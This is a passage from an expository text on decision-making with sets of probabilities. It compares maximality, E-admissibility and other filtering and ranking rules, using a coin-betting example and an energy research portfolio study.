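Here y ranges over all mixtures of options. If x is never best, some y beats it under each model, so the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so a single mixture beats x under every model, and maximality removes x. For option 5, both sides equal 0.05. The left side reaches this value at p = 0.4, where options 2 and 3 tie at 2.4. On the right, the one-fifth and four-fifths mixture beats option 5 by 0.05 at every p.

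Allowing mixtures also adds new options, but few of them are E-admissible. A mixture is E-admissible only if all the options in it are best under the same model. In the coin problem, mixtures of options 2 and 3 are E-admissible because the two tie for best at p = 2/5, as are mixtures of options 1 and 3, which tie for best at p = 2/3. Mixtures of options 1 and 2 are not E-admissible, because the two are equal at p = 1/2, where each is worth 2.0 and option 3 is worth 2.5.

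Utkin and Augustin (2005) point out in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* that drawing lots is no better than choosing the best option under any single model. At p = 0.28, for example, option 2 is worth 2.88 and the mixture only 2.4. Mixtures help the agent reject option 5, but if it is sure of one model, they give it no better choice than options 2 and 3.

### Mixtures of models

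Mixing models means averaging their probabilities, which is different from mixing options. Adding mixtures of models to the set doesn't change which options are maximal, for the same reason that it doesn't affect belief dominance. It can change which options are E-admissible, because an option may be best under a mixture of two models but under neither model alone.

Option 3 is such a case, so E-admissibility would drop it if the coin agent had only the two models p = 0.28 and p = 0.70. The effect is larger in the energy study. Only portfolios 1 and 12 are E-admissible under the three teams' distributions alone, and including all weightings of those distributions raises the total to eight.

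Carranza Alarcón and Destercke (2022), in *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities*, give an example where this detail decides the answer. A system must predict two yes-or-no labels for an item, and a prediction counts as correct only if both labels are right. Four models give these probabilities:

| Labels | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
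| 00 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The best prediction under a model is the most probable pair of labels. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke report that E-admissibility drops 01 because no model ranks it first, while maximality keeps all four predictions. This is correct if only the four models are considered. But an even mixture of models 1 and 4 gives every pair a probability of 0.25, so 01 ties for best. If the models represent a credal set, which contains all such mixtures, both rules keep all four predictions.

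In *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* (2010), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed that E-admissibility distinguishes between any two different sets of probabilities, whatever their shape, because the two sets lead to different choices from at least one menu of options. Pairwise comparisons cannot do this. An observer who saw the coin agent choose only between pairs of options could never tell whether it held the two models 0.28 and 0.70 or the whole range between them, but could tell from its choice among options 1, 2 and 3.

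Levi required the set of candidate models to be convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. This makes sense for someone who is undecided between two experts and regards any weighting of them as reasonable. It is harder to defend when the experts agree on something that their mixtures don't preserve. Suppose two experts both think that breakthroughs in solar and nuclear power are independent, but one gives each breakthrough a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.2. Their even mixture gives each breakthrough a probability of 0.5 and both together a probability of 0.34. Independence would require 0.25, so the breakthroughs are correlated under the mixture.

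Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, drop the convexity requirement. They start from judgements about which options a decision maker would reject from a menu, and work out which probabilities fit those judgements. The set of probabilities that fit can have gaps. If the coin agent would reject option 5 whenever options 1 and 2 were both available, then one of those two must be worth more than 2.35, which is true only when p is below about 0.41 or above about 0.59. The judgement therefore rules out the middle of the range, which no judgement about a single pair of options could do.

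### The cost of computing each rule

Analysts usually describe a credal set through bounds, such as the limits on p in the coin problem, and find expected values with linear programs. A linear program is a search for the numbers that make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while meeting a list of linear constraints. The number needed depends on the rule and on n, the number of options:

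| Rule | Linear programs | With 6 options | With 243 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 2n − 1 | 11 | 485 |
| Maximality | n² − n | 30 | 58,806 |
| E-admissibility | n | 6 | 243 |

Interval dominance requires the lowest and highest value of each option, each found by solving a linear program. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*, solve one fewer program because the option whose lowest value is largest always passes. They also present versions that can stop early, which were faster than the standard ones in simulations unless the bounds on the credal set greatly outnumbered the options and outcomes. Maximality requires a program for each ordered pair of options. For E-admissibility, Utkin and Augustin use one program per option to search the credal set for a model under which that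 option ranks first.

E-admissibility requires the fewest programs, but each is larger because it includes a constraint for every rival. This becomes a serious problem when options are combinations of many smaller choices. Twenty yes-or-no labels give more than a million possible predictions, and so more than a million constraints per program. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke say that E-admissibility is typically harder to compute than maximality in such problems and suggest using the maximal set as an approximation. Finding the maximal set by checking every pair would also be impractical at that size, but they found a much faster method that works when the score is the number of wrong labels.

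If the agent may choose at random among options and the analyst wants to find every E-admissible mixture, the analyst has to check which groups of options can be best under the same model. Troffaes gives a worst case of n! programs for n options, though the number falls sharply when few options are E-admissible. When three of six options are E-admissible, as in the coin problem, the analyst needs at most 3! + 3 = 9 programs.

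Troffaes also suggests applying interval dominance first, since any option it removes would also fail the other two tests. This saves time only if it removes some options, and in the energy study it would remove none of the 13 listed portfolios. He prefers the other two rules for decisions made in stages, where a standard shortcut doesn't work with interval dominance.

### Degrees of E-admissibility

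Jansen and colleagues propose a rule that lies between maximality and E-admissibility. It keeps an option x if, for each rival, there is a model under which x is at least as good, and all the models used lie within a distance ε of one another. When ε is zero, the same model must work for every rival, which is E-admissibility. When ε is large enough to span the whole set of models, the rule becomes maximality. They compare the models to a panel of advisers, where ε limits how far apart the opinions of the advisers used to support x may be. For a given ε, solving one linear program shows whether an option passes.

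Option 5 needs a model with p of at least 0.4125 to match option 2 and a model with p of at most 0.35 to match option 3. The probabilities of heads in these models differ by at least 0.0625, and so do the probabilities of tails. If the distance between models is the sum of these two differences, option 5 passes once ε reaches 0.125.

Jansen and colleagues use their own example to rank two options that are maximal but not E-admissible. The probability of the first of two states lies between 0.3 and 0.8:

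| Option | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a₄ | 0.6 | 11/35 |

Option a₄ passes at ε = 0.2 but a₃ still fails at 0.3, so they suggest a₄ might be the better choice. However, both options fail at every ε if the agent can draw lots between a₁ and a₂. The graded rule is therefore useful only to someone who will not use mixtures. It also measures distance in probabilities, so a small ε does not guarantee that the agent would lose little by choosing the option.

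Jansen and colleagues also measure how firmly an option is E-admissible. The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two models under which the option is best, where distance now means the largest difference in the probability of any one state. In the coin problem, it is about 0.27 for option 3, 0.12 for option 2 and 0.03 for option 1. With three or more states, the models under which an option is best can form a long, thin region, so a second measure, the uniform extent, is based on the largest regular shape that fits inside that region.

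Using these measures to choose an option would treat equally wide ranges of probability as equally important, and an agent without weights has no grounds for that. A very small extent is still a useful warning. In the energy study, portfolio 11 is E-admissible, but if FEEM's distribution gets no weight, it is cheapest only when Harvard's gets between about 80% and 82%, so a small revision of the costs could remove it from the E-admissible set.

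## Why filter options instead of settling on one probability?

A filter can leave an agent with several options, whereas maximising expected value under a single probability usually leaves one. The best-known reason to doubt that a careful person always has such a probability is a problem about an urn. EconPort, an online library for teaching economics, describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays $100 or nothing:

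| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 | b |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1 − b |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Here b is the share of black balls, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No value of b fits both preferences, because the first requires b < 1/3 and the second requires b > 1/3. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the conflict, since there is only one prize and everyone should want the best chance of winning it.

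These preferences break the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that anyone who prefers x to y should also prefer a coin toss between x and some third option z to a coin toss between y and z. Let z be a bet on yellow. Whatever colour is drawn, a toss between A and z wins half as often as C, and a toss between B and z half as often as D. So someone who prefers A to B should prefer half a chance at C to half a chance at D, and therefore C to D.

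Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people neither follow the standard axioms in such cases nor want to, and that nobody can infer even rough probabilities from their choices. Choosing A and D is evidence for this only if both preferences are strict, because someone who thinks b is exactly 1/3 is indifferent within each pair and might pick A and D by chance. That person would switch if the prizes for A and D fell to $99.

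Ellsberg's problem counts against using a single probability, but it does not by itself favour filtering. If b can be anything from 0 to 2/3, belief dominance ranks neither pair, so it permits A and D but equally permits B and C. People who judge each bet by its worst case do choose A and D, but their rule ranks options rather than filters them. Belief dominance keeps the independence axiom but gives up the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

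### Dropping completeness

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), the economist Truman Bewley worked out what remains of expected utility theory without completeness. He starts with a finite set of states and with options that yield some amount of value in each state. He assumes that strict preference is transitive, that more value is better, that slightly changing how much value a preferred option yields does not undo the preference, and that independence holds. He adds conditions on how preferences change when the agent learns that some event is true, and on events with known probabilities.

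He derives a closed convex set of probability distributions from these assumptions. The agent prefers x to y exactly when x has a higher expected value than y under every distribution in the set. In a second theorem, he also derives the scale of value from the agent's preferences, provided that they are complete once the state is known. If the preferences are complete even when the state is unknown, the set contains only one distribution and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

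The coin problem illustrates why this works. Independence makes a comparison depend only on the differences in payoffs. For example, swapping option 6 for option 1 loses 0.1 on heads and gains 0.3 on tails. An agent who accepts that exchange must also accept it at half or double the size, and must accept the sum of any two exchanges it accepts separately. On a graph with the change in payoff on heads on one axis and the change on tails on the other, the acceptable exchanges form a wedge with its tip at zero. If the agent knows only that p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, the exchanges along one edge of the wedge break even at 0.28 and those along the other break even at 0.70. Completeness would widen the wedge into a half-plane, whose single straight edge corresponds to one probability.

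Under Bewley's preference, one option is preferred to another only if it is strictly better under every distribution, so the options left are the same ones that maximality keeps. Because his distributions also give every state positive probability, this version of maximality always removes statewise dominated options.

Bewley argues for dropping completeness while keeping the other axioms. When an agent plays many lotteries with known probabilities, their expected values approximate what it will receive, so violating the axioms would be foolish. He finds no comparable argument for completeness when the probabilities are unknown. In his view, being rational means using reason and information to further one's interests, and those interests need not settle every comparison.

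Some economists would object that choices reveal a complete preference, because a person who picks x over y either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch. Bewley replies that if preference just means choice, then people always do what they want, even under threats of violence. On his account, a person may choose erratically between incomparable options without being irrational, because those choices serve no goal that erratic choosing could defeat.

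Bewley also points out that people who disagree seldom bet with each other. Suppose one official thinks an event has a probability of 0.3 and another thinks 0.6. Both should expect to profit from a bet at a price of 0.45. If each instead has a range of probabilities, they will bet only when one range lies entirely above the other. This evidence is weaker than Ellsberg's, since small bets may not be worth the bother and ordinary dislike of risk discourages large ones. To predict what people do when neither option is better, Bewley must also assume that they keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

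### Preferences that can be defended to anyone

Agents have to choose even when their preferences are incomplete, so Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) use two preference relations to describe the agent in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. By "objective" they mean agreement between people, not truth, and they note that "intersubjective" would be more precise.

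In the energy study, portfolio 1 is cheaper than portfolio 6 under all three teams' distributions, so a committee could defend choosing portfolio 1 over portfolio 6 to every team. The committee could also prefer portfolio 12 to portfolio 1, and nobody could prove it wrong. But it could not convince someone who trusts the Massachusetts distribution, under which portfolio 12 costs almost $5 trillion more than portfolio 1.

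Their first theorem concerns the objective relation. They assume that it is transitive and continuous, satisfies independence, is not indifferent between all options, and favours an option that is at least as good in every state. They require completeness only for options whose payoffs do not depend on the state. These assumptions yield a unique closed convex set of distributions, such that x is at least as good as y exactly when x's expected value is at least as high as y's under every distribution in the set. This relation allows ties under some models, so its strict part is belief dominance.

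The agent uses the subjective relation to choose, so it must be complete, but Gilboa and colleagues relax independence for it. Suppose there are two states and the agent knows nothing about their probabilities. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another does the reverse. The agent might be indifferent between them. If it mixes each half and half with the first option, the first option is unchanged, but the second now pays 1/2 in both states. Independence would require the agent to remain indifferent, but an agent who prefers the certain 1/2 has a sensible explanation and need not be embarrassed. Bet D in Ellsberg's urn has the same appeal, because combining black with yellow removes the uncertainty about b.

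Two further conditions link the relations. Consistency requires the agent to act on every objective preference. Caution requires it to rank a sure option, including one with known odds, at least as high as an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. With the other axioms, these conditions imply that the agent ranks options by their lowest expected value over the same set of distributions, a rule called Γ-maximin. In the urn, A and D have known odds, and nobody can show that B is as good as A or C as good as D, so the agent chooses A over B and D over C.

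Caution is a much stronger requirement than Consistency, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. In the coin problem, Caution requires the agent to rank option 5, a guaranteed 2.35, at least as high as each of the other five, because each of those is worth less than 2.35 at some p. Yet option 5 is not the best option at any p. If the agent drops Caution and accepts full independence instead, it maximises expected value under one distribution from the set. In this theory, the agent may therefore settle on one probability as a last step, although it cannot prove to others that it picked the right one.

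The division between the two relations also depends on judgement. Gilboa and colleagues present their axioms as suggestions about which arguments people find convincing, and compare choosing what counts as hard evidence to choosing a significance level in statistics.

### What the complete rules have in common

Belief dominance is compatible with the main rules for turning an incomplete preference into a complete ranking. Suppose x is worth at least as much as y under every model. Then x's lowest value, highest value and any weighted average of its values are at least as high as y's, and x never falls short of the best option by more than y does under any model. Expected value, Γ-maximin and minimax regret therefore rank x at least as high as y.

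According to Baker and colleagues, Jörg Stoye showed in 2012 that admissibility follows from a set of axioms. Relaxing one of them at a time and adding completeness leads instead to expected utility, worst-case optimisation, minimax regret or α-maxmin, which scores an option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest values. Stoye's set of models contains every distribution over the states, including those that make one state certain, so his result concerns statewise admissibility.

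Each of these rules ranks all the options, but each has a different drawback. Maximising expected utility requires putting weights on the states even when there is no evidence to support those weights. Worst-case optimisation violates independence, as the half-and-half example shows. Under minimax regret, the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for any closed convex set of models. It applies to complete, transitive rankings that satisfy a mild continuity condition and respect every preference on which the models agree. Every such ranking gives each option a score between its lowest and highest expected values. In the coin problem, option 3 would score between 2.28 and 2.70, and option 5 exactly 2.35. The closer a score is to the bottom of its range, the more cautiously the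 agent treats that option, and the degree of caution can differ from option to option.

An agent who has not decided between these rules can therefore filter first, and at least one of the options its eventual rule would rank top will remain. Filtering also prevents a mistake that worst-case optimisation allows. That rule treats an option that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails as equal to one that pays nothing, so an agent who broke the tie at random might take the worthless one. None of this is a reason to stop after filtering, though, because a supporter of any complete rule can regard the axiom that rule gives up as dispensable.

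### From one agent to a group

Danan and colleagues also ask which models a group should use when its members hold different sets. They assume, rather than derive, the unanimity rule, under which each member and the group as a whole prefer one option to another only when all the models in their own set agree. Their theorems show how the group's set must then relate to the members' sets.

In one example, the European Commission is evaluating a climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The most direct Pareto condition requires the Commission to share every preference that both governments hold. If the governments' interests differ enough, the Commission meets this condition exactly when it values outcomes by a weighted sum of the governments' values and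 uses only probabilities that both consider plausible, here 40% to 50%. If the French range were 10% to 30%, no probability would be plausible to both, and the Commission could meet the condition only by giving one government's interests no weight.

That result is severe, and the condition behind it is open to question because people can agree for opposite reasons. Suppose two neighbours both support a new road. One wants more visitors and thinks the road will bring them, while the other wants fewer and thinks it will keep them away. They cannot both be right about the road, so their agreement is a poor reason to build it.

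Danan and colleagues therefore restrict the condition to options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. The condition then holds exactly when the group's values are again a weighted sum and each of its models is either a member's model or a mixture of members' models. The Commission can then use any probabilities from 10% to 60%, even if the French range is 10% to 30%.

The group's set may be smaller than this pool. Baker and colleagues describe the theorem as requiring belief dominance over everyone's combined beliefs, but the Commission would also satisfy it by using a single probability of 45%. The theorem limits which models a group may use but doesn't determine whether the group should settle on one. Danan and colleagues note that a wider set leaves more options open and so gives policymakers more flexibility.

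In 2014, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed that a planner should prefer one policy to another only if it is better under every mixture of people's beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) places this proposal within Danan and colleagues' framework and objects that the proposal cannot rank every pair of policies.

### Choosing from a whole menu

All these theorems start from comparisons between two options, and such comparisons cannot distinguish maximality from E-admissibility. The difference appears in a choice function, which takes any finite menu of options and returns those the agent does not reject. An agent rejects an option when it is sure that the menu contains a better one, even if it cannot say which.

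Both rules satisfy some basic conditions. Adding the same payoffs to every option on a menu doesn't change which options are allowed. Exchanges that the agent welcomes remain welcome when combined or scaled up or down, and a guaranteed gain is always welcome. If the agent strictly wants an exchange, it would give up at least some small amount for it.

One more condition is enough to characterise each rule:

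- Maximality: the agent rejects an option from a menu exactly when it would reject that option in a choice against some single rival on the menu.
- E-admissibility: if the agent would reject an option once mixtures of its rivals were on the menu, it also rejects the option when only the rivals themselves are there.

A choice function that meets the basic conditions is maximality for some set of probability distributions if it also meets the first extra condition, and E-admissibility for some set if it also meets the second. Neither result requires the set to be closed or convex.

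The two extra conditions conflict over option 5. A mixture of options 2 and 3 beats it at every p, but neither option does so alone. The condition for E-admissibility therefore requires the agent to reject option 5, while the condition for maximality requires the agent to keep it. The two conditions conflict in this way on some menu whenever the set contains at least two distributions, so an agent who accepts both of them along with the basic conditions must maximise expected value under a single distribution.

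Supporters of sets must give up one of the two, and which one depends mainly on whether the agent can draw lots and will abide by the result.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A theorem by the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied how to act on data, gives critics a stronger argument for a single probability. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the example of a policymaker who will see trial results before deciding whether to introduce a costly social programme. An option here is a decision rule, such as introducing the programme if its average benefit in the trial exceeds its cost. The state is the programme's true benefit, and each rule has an expected value for each possible true benefit.

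If there are finitely many states and the agent can choose mixtures of options, then every statewise admissible option maximises expected value under at least one probability distribution over the states. This is the simplest form of Wald's complete class theorem. Versions with infinitely many states need further conditions.

To prove it, take an admissible option x and write v(y, s) for the value of an option y in state s. Let K be the set of all lists of differences v(y, s) − v(x, s), with one entry per state, where y can be any option or mixture. Let Q be the set of all lists whose entries are all positive. K and Q have no list in common, because otherwise some y would be better than x in every state.

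Both sets are convex, so a hyperplane separates them. In two dimensions this is simply a line with K on one side and Q on the other. In general it means that there are weights wₛ, not all zero, such that

Σ wₛqₛ ≥ 0 ≥ Σ wₛkₛ for every list q in Q and every list k in K.

No weight can be negative, because a list in Q with a huge entry in that state would then make the first sum negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities pₛ. The second inequality becomes

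Σ pₛ v(y, s) ≤ Σ pₛ v(x, s) for every y,

so x is best under those probabilities.

The proof needs mixtures to make K convex. As Furtado shows for decision rules, a mixture's expected values are weighted averages of its options' expected values, so random choice adds the points between options. Without mixtures, K in the coin problem is just six points, and the theorem fails. Options 4 and 5 are statewise admissible among the six, but neither is best at any p from 0 to 1. They stop being admissible when the agent can choose at random. For example, choosing option 2 with probability 5/6 and option 3 with probability 1/6 is worth 0.5 on heads and about 3.67 on tails, while option 4 is worth 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails.

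Wald's theorem doesn't use what the agent knows about the states, so the prior it supplies for option 6 is one the agent has already ruled out. Danan and colleagues prove a version that uses the agent's set of models. They replace Q with the lists that have a positive expected value under every model, and the separating weights then correspond to a model in the set. So if mixtures are available, every option that belief dominance keeps is best under at least one of the agent's models.

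### Why not just pick a prior?

A prior is a probability distribution that an agent adopts before seeing further evidence. A critic can argue that if every surviving option is best under some prior, an agent who chooses one of them acts as if it believed that prior, so it might as well state a prior at the start. Others could then inspect the prior, the agent could rank every option, and using the same prior throughout would protect the agent from any series of bets that is certain to lose money.

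But the theorem starts with an option and works back to a prior. In the coin problem, options 1, 2 and 3 each get a prior from within the agent's range, so the theorem cannot help the agent choose among them. Someone who already wanted option 1 could claim that p is 0.67, but the theorem gives no reason to believe it.

A prior also affects decisions beyond the current one. An agent that believes p is 0.67 should pay up to 0.67 for a bet that returns 1 on heads, even though its evidence allows p to be 0.28. Choosing option 1 once does not commit the agent to paying that price.

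The critic can fairly reply that choosing option 1 is no less arbitrary than choosing 0.67 if neither choice has a reason behind it. Filtering still leaves an arbitrary step, but postpones it until the agent has used all its evidence. The agent can justify each earlier rejection to anyone who accepts the set of models. It can then make the last choice on grounds that the models leave out, such as what a committee will agree to.

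The critic's argument also fails when mixtures are unavailable. A government that chose portfolio 9 or 10 in the energy study would not be acting as if it trusted some weighting of the three teams, because neither portfolio is the best choice under any weighting.

Leonard Savage's axioms are the usual foundation for using a single prior, but he did not claim that they apply everywhere. *Making decisions in large worlds* notes that he restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which you can always think through the possible consequences before you act. In a large world, some decisions cannot be worked out until you face them. Twenty years of energy research is plausibly a large world, since nobody can list in advance everything it might turn up. But a coin toss with two outcomes is a small world, so an agent who declines to name a single probability there cannot appeal to Savage's restriction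 and has to justify its refusal by its lack of evidence about the coin.

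## How is one option chosen when many remain?

Belief dominance leaves the coin agent with four options and the government with ten portfolios, but each can carry out only one. They could score every option with a single number and take the best, or apply a further test to the remaining options.

### Five ranking rules

The main ranking rules start from V(x, f), the expected value of option x under model f, and combine its values across the set of models in different ways:

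Γ-maximin picks the option with the highest value of: min over f of V(x, f).

Γ-maximax picks the option with the highest value of: max over f of V(x, f).

α-maxmin picks the option with the highest value of: α × min over f of V(x, f) + (1 − α) × max over f of V(x, f).

Minimax regret picks the option with the lowest value of: max over f of [max over y of V(y, f) − V(x, f)].

Smooth ambiguity aversion picks the option with the highest value of: Σ μ(f) φ(V(x, f)).

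Γ-maximin scores each option under its least favourable model, and Γ-maximax under its most favourable. The agent sets α between 0 and 1, where 1 gives Γ-maximin and 0 gives Γ-maximax. An option's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best option under that model. In the smooth rule, μ(f) is the weight on each model, and φ is a function that rises more and more slowly, so a loss under one model counts for more than an equal gain under another.

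In the coin problem, the probability of heads p lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and an option's regret is always largest at one end of that range:

| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | α-maxmin score at α = 1/2 | Regret at p = 0.28 | Regret at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.04 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 2.49 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 1.55 |
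| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.86 | 1.95 | 0.02 |

Γ-maximin picks option 5, whose lowest value is 2.35, compared with 2.28 for option 3. Γ-maximax picks option 2. Minimax regret also picks option 5, whose largest regret is 0.53, compared with 0.60 for option 3. α-maxmin picks option 2 when α is below 1/7, option 3 when α is from 1/7 to 5/6, and option 5 when α is above 5/6.

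The smooth rule requires weights on the candidate models, which the agent was assumed not to have. Suppose the agent puts half the weight on p = 0.28 and half on p = 0.70, and uses φ(v) = −exp(−v/τ), where a larger τ means more tolerance of ambiguity. The rule then picks option 3 if τ is above about 0.10 and option 5 if τ is lower.

### What each rule overlooks

Option 5 guarantees only 0.07 more than option 3 and yields 0.35 less at the other end of the range, a loss that Γ-maximin ignores. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Troffaes points out that Γ-maximin and Γ-maximax usually return a single option even when the agent is completely ignorant. For example, Γ-maximin would still pick option 5 if p could be anything from 0 to 1. Troffaes considers the two rules appropriate for someone who cares only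 about the most pessimistic or most optimistic answer.

Minimax regret depends on which other options are available. If option 2 is removed, the best value at p = 0.28 falls from 2.88 to 2.35. The largest regret is then 0.10 for option 3 and 0.45 for option 5, so the agent should switch from 5 to 3, although it was never going to choose option 2. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives a similar case in which adding a new stock makes an investor switch from one existing stock to another. He thinks this is a good reason to reject the rule when the agent knows nothing about the states.

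Equal weights have a different fault, which is that splitting or duplicating a scenario can change the choice. Denœux illustrates this by splitting one of the investor's three economic scenarios in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. This doesn't affect what any stock pays, but the investor now has four equally weighted scenarios, and a different stock has the best average. In the energy study, portfolio 2 is cheapest with equal weights on the three teams, but portfolio 4 would be cheapest if FEEM's distribution appeared twice because two groups had published the same survey.

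Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved a result that favours α-maxmin for an agent who is ignorant of the states. They required that the choice respect statewise dominance and stay the same when options or states are renamed, when a duplicate state is deleted, or when the menu shrinks but keeps some of the previous winners. Under these conditions and some regularity assumptions, the choice depends only on the best and worst outcome of each option.

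But an agent that looks only at the best and worst cases ignores which states they occur in. Option 2's lowest and highest values are both higher than option 1's, so α-maxmin does not pick option 1 for any α. Yet option 1 is the best of the six for every p above 2/3. The requirement that the names of states should not matter is also strong when applied to rival experts, since a committee may have reasons to trust one team's methods more than another's.

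### The rules applied to the energy study

Baker and colleagues applied the same rules to the energy portfolios, where lower costs are better. In the table, the budgets are in millions of dollars a year and the other amounts are in billions. The averages and regrets are calculated from the costs they reported for each team.

| Rule | Portfolio | Research budget | Average cost | Highest cost | Lowest cost | Largest regret |
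|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2 | 59 | 20,484 | 24,434 | 15,213 | 1,687 |
| Γ-maximin | 12 | 239 | 21,358 | 22,747 | 20,003 | 4,861 |
| Γ-maximax | 1 | 47 | 21,085 | 25,442 | 15,142 | 2,695 |
| Minimax regret | 5 | 78 | 20,613 | 24,163 | 16,162 | 1,416 |

The choice of rule changes the research budget by a factor of five and determines which experts influence the decision. All the listed portfolios cost most under FEEM's distribution and least under the Massachusetts one, so Γ-maximin amounts to trusting FEEM alone and Γ-maximax to trusting Massachusetts alone. No value of α gives Harvard's experts any influence. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares portfolios under one team's distribution at a time, so a team gets no extra influence by expecting high costs for every portfolio.

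Portfolio 12 is a costly precaution. It saves $1,687 billion compared with portfolio 2 if FEEM is right but costs $4,790 billion more if Massachusetts is right, and it has the largest regret of the ten remaining portfolios. When Baker and colleagues ranked their 13 listed portfolios under about 5,150 evenly spaced weightings of the teams, portfolio 12 was among the worst three in half of the rankings.

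As α rose in steps of 0.1, the choice moved from portfolio 1 to 2, then 4, 13 and 12. Portfolio 2 ranked first from 0.1 to 0.6, so committee members could disagree widely about pessimism and still choose it. Under the smooth rule with equal weights, the choice moved through portfolios 2, 4, 5, 13 and 12 as tolerance of ambiguity fell. Portfolio 5 ranked first only for tolerances between about $6.0 trillion and $6.2 trillion, and few committees could state their tolerance that precisely.

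### Does the filter ever remove the winner?

The filter can remove some of a rule's top-scoring options but never all of them, because every rule above scores a dominating option at least as high as the option it dominates.

To prove this, Baker and colleagues take the options that tie for best and discard any that another of them dominates. At least one remains, and no option outside the tie can dominate it, because that option would also be best and so would be part of the tie.

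Without the filter, a worst-case rule can return a dominated option. Suppose the coin problem had a seventh option that paid 3.07 on heads and 2.07 on tails, giving it an expected value of 2.07 + p. At p = 0.28 it would be worth 2.35, the same as option 5, and at every higher p it would be worth more, so it would dominate option 5. But the two would have the same lowest value, 2.35, and the same largest regret, 0.53, so they would tie under both Γ-maximin and minimax regret.

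Some rules can choose a dominated option because they score each option on only some of the models. According to Baker and colleagues, Iancu and Trichakis were the first to notice this problem, in worst-case solutions to linear problems. An option with the best weighted average cannot be dominated if every model has positive weight, because a better value under any one model raises the average. Smooth ambiguity aversion also rules out dominated options under this condition.

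Troffaes proves that every Γ-maximax option is E-admissible and every Γ-maximin option is maximal. A Γ-maximax option has the highest value that any option has under any model, so it must be the best option under the model where it reaches that value. A Γ-maximin option is maximal because a rival that was better under every model would have a higher lowest value. But a Γ-maximin option need not be E-admissible, as option 5 shows. This conflict disappears if the agent can draw lots, because the mixture of options 2 and 3 has a higher lowest value than option 5.

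The filter also keeps options that none of the ranking rules picked, which in the energy study are portfolios 3, 9, 10 and 11. Baker and colleagues argue for showing such options to a committee, and portfolio 3 supports their case. It ranked in the top four under half of the weightings and rarely fell below sixth, so a committee could find it easier to agree on than a portfolio that one team loves and another hates.

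### Rules for use after filtering

Levi intended E-admissibility as the first of several tests. If several options pass, the agent may prefer those that keep the others open for later, and then may compare their security, meaning how bad the worst result could be. In the coin problem, options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, and option 3 is the most secure of these whether the agent compares lowest payoffs or lowest expected values. An agent that considers only security and applies Γ-maximin to all six options would choose option 5 instead.

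Levi's procedure is sensitive to the menu in its own way. If only options 3 and 5 are available, the agent should choose option 5, which is more secure. If option 2 is added, option 5 is no longer E-admissible and the agent should choose option 3. Levi could reply that option 2 matters even though nobody chooses it, because once it is available, for every value of p, option 2 or option 3 has a higher expected utility than option 5.

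Bewley's rule is to keep the status quo unless some alternative is better under every model. Under this rule, an agent that holds option 4 should switch to option 5, the only option that is better under every model. An agent that holds option 6 should switch to option 1, and agents that hold any of the other four should keep what they have. Two agents with the same information and values can therefore end up with different options because they started with different ones. This makes the rule harder to defend as advice than as a prediction, unless switching has drawbacks that the models leave out.

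The rule also doesn't determine which improvement to choose if there are several. An agent that starts with no bet, worth 0, should accept any of the six options instead. A government that now funds all five technologies at the low level, for $16 million a year, is in a similar position. That portfolio is dominated, so the government has good reason to change it, but it may find several portfolios that are better under every team's distribution.

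Robust satisficing sets a level of value that would be good enough and picks the option that reaches it under the widest range of models. If the coin agent needs 2.35, option 5 provides it at every p. If it needs 2.5, option 5 never provides it, and option 3 does over the widest range, from p = 0.50 up. For targets above about 2.64, option 2 has the widest range. The choice therefore depends on the target, which the agent must justify on grounds outside the set of models. Comparing widths also brings back the problem of unstated weights.

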